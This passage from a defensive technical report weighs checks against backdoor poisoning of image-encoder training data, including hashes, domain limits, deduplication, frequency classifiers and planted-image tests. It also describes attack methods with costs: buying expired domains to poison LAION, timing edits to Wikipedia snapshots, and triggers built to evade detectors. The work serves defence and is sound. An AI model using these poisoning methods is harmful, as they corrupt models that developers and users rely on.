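Adding poisons reduced the number that got past ASSET. Against Spectral and ABL, it usually worked better for the attacker than the argument predicts. Pan and colleagues explain that a high poison rate can make clean and poisoned images harder to separate, because the detector no longer has a mostly clean dataset to compare them with. That wouldn't happen with 20,000 poisons in a billion images, which is only 20 per million. At such low rates, extra poisons would more likely help the detector, if they made any difference.

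An attacker can also try to make the poisons look less like a group. Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard against an attacker who had full knowledge of it and used two alternative wordings in the poisons. This reduced TraceGuard's recall on one attack to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. For another attack, changing both the images and the wording reduced recall to 1%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate without any defence from 87% to 8%.

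## Which checks during data collection and curation could take the detectors' place?

All the detectors described so far examine images that a developer has already collected, and most need an encoder trained on those images. Checks during collection and curation usually take much less computation, and some also use information that isn't in the picture, such as which website it came from and whether the file has changed. There seem to be no published tests of these checks against backdoors in image-only encoders, so we have to judge them by how they work and by tests on other data.

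### Comparing files with their hashes

Many public image collections are lists of web addresses, and everyone who uses a list downloads the pictures from the original websites. An attacker can exploit the delay between indexing and download. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain (its registered name), the domain expires, and anyone can then buy it and put a different picture at the old address.

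Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of 408 million captioned images, for $60 a year. That is about 40,000 images, or 60 times as many as the 650 Rottweiler poisons. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000, because collecting them had taken nearly a year and some of the domains hosting them had already expired.

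The buyer of a domain can't change the captions in the list. In a simulated attack on CLIP, replacing 1,000 images in LAION-400M still made the model misclassify one chosen picture 60% of the time. An attacker has more freedom against an image-only encoder, because the captions don't matter and any address can serve a picture of a Rottweiler with a coloured square.

The defence is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one byte of the file produces a completely different hash. The makers of the list record each image's hash when they index it, and anyone who later downloads the image recomputes the hash and discards the file if the two differ. This requires no passes through a neural network. A billion images take up 100 terabytes, which one processor core could hash in 56 hours at 500 megabytes per second. Their hashes, at 32 bytes each, take up 32 gigabytes.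 Carlini and colleagues added the check to the most popular download program, and the makers of six lists, including LAION-400M, now publish hashes.

The hash check catches every file that somebody replaced after indexing, whatever the trigger looks like, so it works as well against CTRL as against a coloured square. But it also rejects files that changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing or re-encoding its pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, a list from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. The check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the available images. A newer list should lose a smaller share.

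More tolerant comparisons have their own problems. A perceptual hash tolerates slight changes to a picture, but an attacker can adjust a poison until its hash matches the original's. The researchers also compared CLIP embeddings from different dates, which takes one pass if the old embeddings are available. They counted an image as changed if the cosine similarity was below 0.99. About five months after the release of LAION-400M, 175 million images, or 43% of the list, had changed by this measure.

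Combining the hash with a check of who owns the domain seems more useful. Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks on CC3M by searching for domains that somebody had bought since the list's release and whose images had changed. Among domains with more than ten images, only three matched, and none was malicious. One belonged to a domain trader whose server returned an advertisement for every request. The other two had briefly lapsed but still had the same owners, who had re-encoded their images. A developer who rejected changed files only from domains like these would keep almost all of the 1.8 million changed images. The combined check would miss an attacker who had owned the website all along or had broken into it.

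A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since somebody indexed it, so an image poisoned before then will still match. This is a serious gap for encoders like DINOv2, whose developers had no earlier trusted copy to compare with. If an attacker posts 650 altered Rottweiler photos on a new website and the next crawl collects them, every photo will pass the hash check.

### Limits per source and repeated visits

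A developer can also limit how many images they accept from each domain. The images in LAION-400M come from 5.6 million domains, an average of 73 per domain. The $60 attack costs so little because the attacker buys the domains with the most images per dollar. At $10 per domain, $60 buys six domains with about 40,000 images in total. With a limit of 100 images per domain, those six could contribute at most 600. Getting 40,000 images into the collection would then take 400 domains and about $4,000.

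Such a limit requires no passes, but it only makes the attack more expensive. Even 600 images is close to the 650 that poisoned ImageNet-100. In the previous section's example, an attacker had to upload 60,000 poisons to get 300 past curation and a detector. Uploading that many under this limit would take 600 domains and cost about $6,000, which an organised attacker could afford.

The limit has to apply to each registered domain, because its owner can create any number of subdomains. Photo-sharing sites need a different rule, since a single domain may host pictures from millions of people. The developer could limit images per uploader on those sites, if they reveal who uploaded each image, but an attacker can open many accounts. No published test seems to show how much either limit lowers an attack's success rate or how many useful images it removes.

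Carlini and colleagues mention a stricter check for captioned images: trust an image and its caption only if they appear together on many different websites. In image-only collections, requiring an image to appear on many sites would probably remove most personal photos, because they appear in only one place. It would also favour widely copied images, which deduplication is supposed to reduce.

The time of collection matters when an attacker can change a page only briefly. For example, anyone can edit Wikipedia, but moderators undo most vandalism. Wikipedia also publishes regular snapshots, which record its articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore edit an article just before it is recorded, and the snapshot will keep the edit even if a moderator soon removes it from the live page. By a cautious estimate, an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English articles this way.

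One remedy is to record the articles in random order over 24 hours. Moderators take about 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so a bad edit made at a random time would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time (1 − 2.5/24). Another is to delay publishing the snapshot and apply any corrections made in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch from 50% to 90%.

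These estimates are for text, but a developer could apply a similar check to images by downloading each one twice, a few weeks apart, and keeping only the files that haven't changed. This takes no passes but doubles the download, from 100 to 200 terabytes per billion images. The check would catch a picture that a moderator removed between downloads, but not a poison that stays online. Moderators are unlikely to remove a CTRL poison because it looks like an ordinary photo.

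### Do ordinary quality filters remove planted content?

The filters developers use to remove unsuitable material after the download might also remove poisons, but the best evidence comes from text and isn't encouraging. In their July 2026 study of web comments, Graf and colleagues replaced real comments in saved web pages with planted ones and ran the pages through the filters of a published language-model pipeline. General rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained. Overall, 5.5% of the pages with planted comments survived, compared with 7.2% of the pages with their original comments.

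As a poison detector, these filters have a recall of 94.5% and a false positive rate of 92.8%. They removed most of the planted comments only because they removed most comments of any kind. Since 5.5% of planted comments survived, compared with 7.2% of natural ones, an attacker would have to post about 1.3 times as many comments as if the filters removed both at the same rate. A separate deduplication step made no difference.

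How a pipeline extracted text from a page affected planted text more than how it filtered for quality. The researchers also considered planting text in online advertisements, but browsers load these with a script after the page has arrived. Many crawlers save only the original page, so the advertisements never reached the training text. In another test, having a language model rewrite the documents removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

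Images may show a similar pattern. Resizing and recompressing a photo could weaken a faint trigger, but a 50-pixel square would probably survive. DINOv2's filters for pornography and faces would not affect a Rottweiler photo with a coloured square on it. Nobody seems to have counted how many planted images survive such filters.

### Deduplication and balanced sampling

Deduplication starts with a copy-detection network, which gives edited versions of the same photo similar embeddings. For DINOv2, Oquab and colleagues looked up each image's 64 nearest neighbours and linked pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.6. *MONET* (2026) describes a higher threshold of 0.75. This step removed most of the 8% of images discarded as duplicates and left 111.5 million. The developers found simple perceptual hashes unreliable because flipping or cropping a picture could change its hash as much as replacing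 it with a different picture.

The copy-detection network is often a ResNet-50, which needs about 8 billion operations per image, roughly a quarter of a ViT-B pass, so this step takes about 23 GPU-hours per billion images. Comparing all pairs of a billion embeddings with 512 numbers each would take another 10¹⁸ × 2 × 512 operations, or about 2,800 GPU-hours. A common shortcut, described in *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), is to sort the images into 16,000 clusters and compare only images in the same cluster. If the clusters were equally large, the comparisons would take about 11 GPU-minutes. Deduplication can also reuse existing embeddings. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (2023) did this for about two billion images and reports that modest computing resources were enough.

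Deduplication works against an attacker who makes many poisons from few photos. If the attacker pastes the square on 20 slightly different versions of each of 650 photos, deduplication should reduce the 13,000 poisons to about 650. If it groups one poison with its clean original and the developer keeps one image from each group at random, the poison stays in the dataset half the time. With nine clean copies in the group, it stays a tenth of the time.

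Deduplication probably does little against one trigger on 650 different photos. Developers train copy-detection networks to recognise a photo even when somebody has added text or a sticker, so the networks should mostly ignore the square trigger. Deduplication may still help detectors indirectly, because removing repeats like the placeholder images that Huang and colleagues found in CC3M would reduce false alarms.

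Balanced sampling can keep poisons at a lower or higher rate than other images, depending on the size of their cluster. Suppose a developer draws equally from 25,000 clusters to reduce DINOv3's 17 billion raw images to 1.689 billion. Each cluster then supplies about 68,000 images, a tenth of the average cluster's 680,000. If the 650 poisons are in a large cluster of 6.8 million images, about six or seven survive, but in a small cluster of 100,000, about 440 do. The real method balances five levels of clusters, so the numbers would differ. An ordinary encoder groups the poisons with clean photos of the same subject, and both are equally likely to survive, so the poisons' share of the target category stays the same.

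An attacker can also make poisoned images more likely to be kept by choosing a subject that the developers want more of. For DINOv2, Oquab and colleagues retrieved 2.75 million web images from clusters that matched a dataset of pet photos and kept a million of them, or 36%. At most 17% of the full pool of 744 million web images entered the final collection.

### Classifiers for frequency artefacts

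A picture can also be written as a sum of waves, as in the CTRL attack. In natural photos, slow waves dominate because brightness and colour mostly change gradually. A pasted square has sharp edges, which add fast waves. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) found extra fast waves in all the triggers it examined, including some that people can hardly see.

They built a detector that doesn't need examples of the attacker's trigger. It works in four steps:

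1. Take a set of clean images and make an altered copy of each one by adding a white or coloured block, random noise, a shadow or a faint second picture.
2. Convert the clean and altered images into wave strengths.
3. Train a small network to tell the two groups apart.
4. Run the network on the suspect images.

The detector found an average of 98.5% of images with triggers. Half of the test images were clean, so we can calculate the false positive rate from the overall accuracy, which is the average of the recall and the share of clean images that passed. For example, with 94.1% accuracy and 90.5% recall, 2 × 94.1 − 90.5 = 97.7% of the clean images passed and the detector flagged 2.3%. These are the results for a white square, with the last column calculated in this way:

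| Clean images used for training | Test images | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 2.3% |
| Faces | Faces | 96.9% | 1.5% |
| German traffic signs | German traffic signs | 92.6% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | 99.6% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-10, then 100 traffic signs | German traffic signs | 96.0% | 17.1% |

Converting a 224-pixel colour image takes only about 135 million operations (three colours, each with two multiplications of 224-by-224 matrices). This is 0.4% of a ViT-B forward pass, or 23 minutes on one GPU for a billion images. A ResNet-18 classifier would add about a tenth of a ViT-B forward pass per image. Zeng and colleagues found that triggers were easier to separate in images wider than 160 pixels, so a simpler classifier might be enough.

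The false positive rate is a much bigger problem. Even at the best rate in the table, 1.5%, the detector would flag 15 million of a billion clean images, and at the rate for an unfamiliar kind of image, it would flag 631 million. Web images are more varied than faces or traffic signs. Many contain captions, logos or screenshots with sharp edges, which the detector might mistake for the added blocks it was trained to flag. The researchers also found fast waves in faces from an older kind of image generator, so the detector might flag many harmless AI-generated pictures.

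Attackers can also design triggers without these artefacts. Zeng and colleagues made a smooth trigger that worked 97% of the time on CIFAR-10 when 10% of the training images carried it. After they retrained the detector with this trigger, it was 82.5% accurate on the trigger and found 89.4% of images with other smoothed triggers. But the defender had to know about smooth triggers first. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) describes a later attack that searches for triggers with little effect on the picture or its frequencies.

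All of these tests used labelled data. CTRL strengthens the same few frequencies in every poisoned image, so a frequency classifier is an obvious defence to try, but there seems to be no published result. CTRL is also not the only attack of this kind. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces another trigger that people can't see.

The detector by Gupta and Passerone also checks images before training, but it uses embeddings instead of frequencies. It runs each image through ImageBind, a public encoder, and a simple classifier then decides whether the image has been altered. The best version made no mistakes on the held-out part of a 1,000-image dataset, half of which was altered. However, the alterations were noise patterns designed to make an already trained classifier fail, and the researchers didn't test backdoor triggers.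 Detection was also less reliable for a method that makes the noise as faint as possible. ImageBind's image encoder is a ViT-H, so a billion images would take about 710 GPU-hours (7.3 × 97).

### Searching for a patch that keeps coming back

The attack by Saha and colleagues places the same coloured square at a random spot in about 650 otherwise different photos. A developer could search for this repetition directly, without training a detection model. No one seems to have published a test of such a search as a poison filter, so what follows is only a sketch.

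Image-matching programs find the same detail in two photos by picking out distinctive points, such as corners, and computing a short code from the pixels around each one. The coloured square should produce nearly the same codes wherever the attacker pastes it. With 100 points per image and 8 bytes per code, the codes for a billion images would take up 800 gigabytes. If a processor core needs 20 milliseconds per image, computing them would take about 5,600 core-hours (10⁹ × 0.02 / 3,600) and no passes. Sorting the codes would then bring identical ones together.

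The search for repeated patches should follow deduplication, because otherwise every detail of a copied photo would count as a repeat. Even then, most repeated patches would be harmless, such as watermarks, logos, play buttons and emoji.

The subjects of the photos might help distinguish a trigger from a watermark. A stock-photo watermark appears on pictures of all kinds of subjects, while the square appears only on Rottweilers. The developer could check this with the clusters from curation, which group images by subject. A dog breeder's logo would still look suspicious. People would therefore need to examine the remaining patches, but they would look at each patch once instead of at every image that contains it. If 100,000 patches remained and each took ten seconds, the review would take about 280 hours, a fifth of the time needed to check 5 million flagged images.

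An attacker could put ten different squares on 65 photos each, and a search for patches that occur at least 100 times would miss them all. The encoder might still learn the backdoor if the squares differed only in colour, since methods like BYOL train it to ignore colour shifts. The search would also miss CTRL, which leaves no separate patch to match. Abbasi and colleagues note that cleaning a dataset works well against patches that an attacker reuses but poorly against triggers made separately for each image. They recommend several layers of defence.

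The table compares the checks. The costs are estimates for a billion images, and a pass means a ViT-B pass.

| Check | Cost | Could catch | Would miss | Test results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes from indexing | No passes, 56 core-hours | Any file replaced later | Images poisoned before indexing | 62% of the CC3M files still online had changed |
| Limit per domain or uploader | No passes | Large batches from one source | Poisons spread over many sources | No test found |
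| Two downloads, weeks apart | No passes, twice the download | Short-lived changes | Poisons that stay online | Only estimates for Wikipedia text |
| Ordinary quality filters | Varies | Poisons that also look like low-quality material | Normal-looking photos | In text, 5.5% of planted and 7.2% of natural comments survived |
| Deduplication | A quarter of a pass, plus the search | Many poisons made from few photos | One trigger on different photos | No test on image poisons found |
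| Balanced sampling | About one pass, often part of curation | Some poisons of common subjects | Many poisons of rare subjects | No test on poisons found |
| Frequency classifier | About a tenth of a pass | Sharp patches and some faint noise | Smooth triggers | False positive rates of 1.5% to 63% on labelled data |
| Repeated-patch search | No passes, 5,600 core-hours | One patch on many photos | CTRL and patches that vary | No test found |

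TraceGuard isn't in the table because it needs captions. None of the image-only checks can replace a detector for every kind of poison, but several need little enough compute to be used together. Their combined effect is hard to predict, because each one changes the images that reach the next.

### Measuring recall with planted images

A developer could measure the combined effect of these checks by planting harmless marked images in the raw collection and counting how many survive each stage, much as Graf and colleagues did with comments. The marks would resemble those used in real attacks, such as coloured squares, CTRL patterns and imitation watermarks, and each type would appear on photos of a single subject.

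Each marked image would need a control, a similar photo without the mark. Otherwise the developer couldn't tell whether a filter removed an image because of the mark or for some other reason. The share that a stage removes because of the mark is

1 − (survival rate of marked images / survival rate of controls).

For the planted comments, this gives 1 − 5.5/7.2, or 24%, although the filters removed 94.5% of them in total. An invented example for images could look like this:

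| After this stage | Marked images left | Controls left | Removed because of the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting | 100,000 | 100,000 | |
| Deduplication | 60,000 | 90,000 | 33% |
| Sampling | 6,000 | 9,000 | 0% |
| Detector | 300 | 8,950 | 95% |

In this example, sampling removes 90% of the marked images, but it removes the controls at the same rate, so it gives no protection of its own. From the 300 marked images that remain, the developer would also learn that the detector can miss as many poisons as some attacks need.

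The number of different marks matters more than the number of images. A detector like PatchSearch may find nearly all the images with a given mark or none of them, so 650 images with the same mark are closer to one trial than to 650. If the pipeline caught all of 60 independently chosen marks, the developer could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than about 5% of similar attacks (3/60). At 650 images per mark, 39,000 marked images would have to reach the detector. If curation keeps a tenth of them, the developer would have to plant 390,000 in the raw collection.

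So many marks could disturb the test, because they might fill PatchSearch's top 20 and push out a real attacker's trigger. The developer knows which files are planted, so they could rank the patches again without them. Planting fewer marks in each of several runs would be more realistic, but each run would need its own detection model, which would take the 1,600 to 10,000 GPU-hours estimated earlier for a ViT-B.

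The developer also has to remove the planted images before training the final encoder, or the test itself could create a backdoor. A list of the images' hashes would be enough to find and remove them, if the developer updates it whenever a pipeline stage resizes or re-encodes the files. The detection model still has to train on the planted images, or it won't learn their marks.

Putting the marked images on public websites would also test the source checks, but other developers might collect them by accident. To avoid this, Graf and colleagues altered saved pages and tested the posting step on their own machines. An image developer could add most of the marked images after the download and serve the rest from private test websites that only its own crawler can reach.

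The results would apply only to the kinds of marks tested. A pipeline that removes every coloured square may still miss every CTRL image, and an attacker may use a trigger that the test didn't include. It would help if a separate team chose the marks and kept them secret from the people who set the detector's thresholds.
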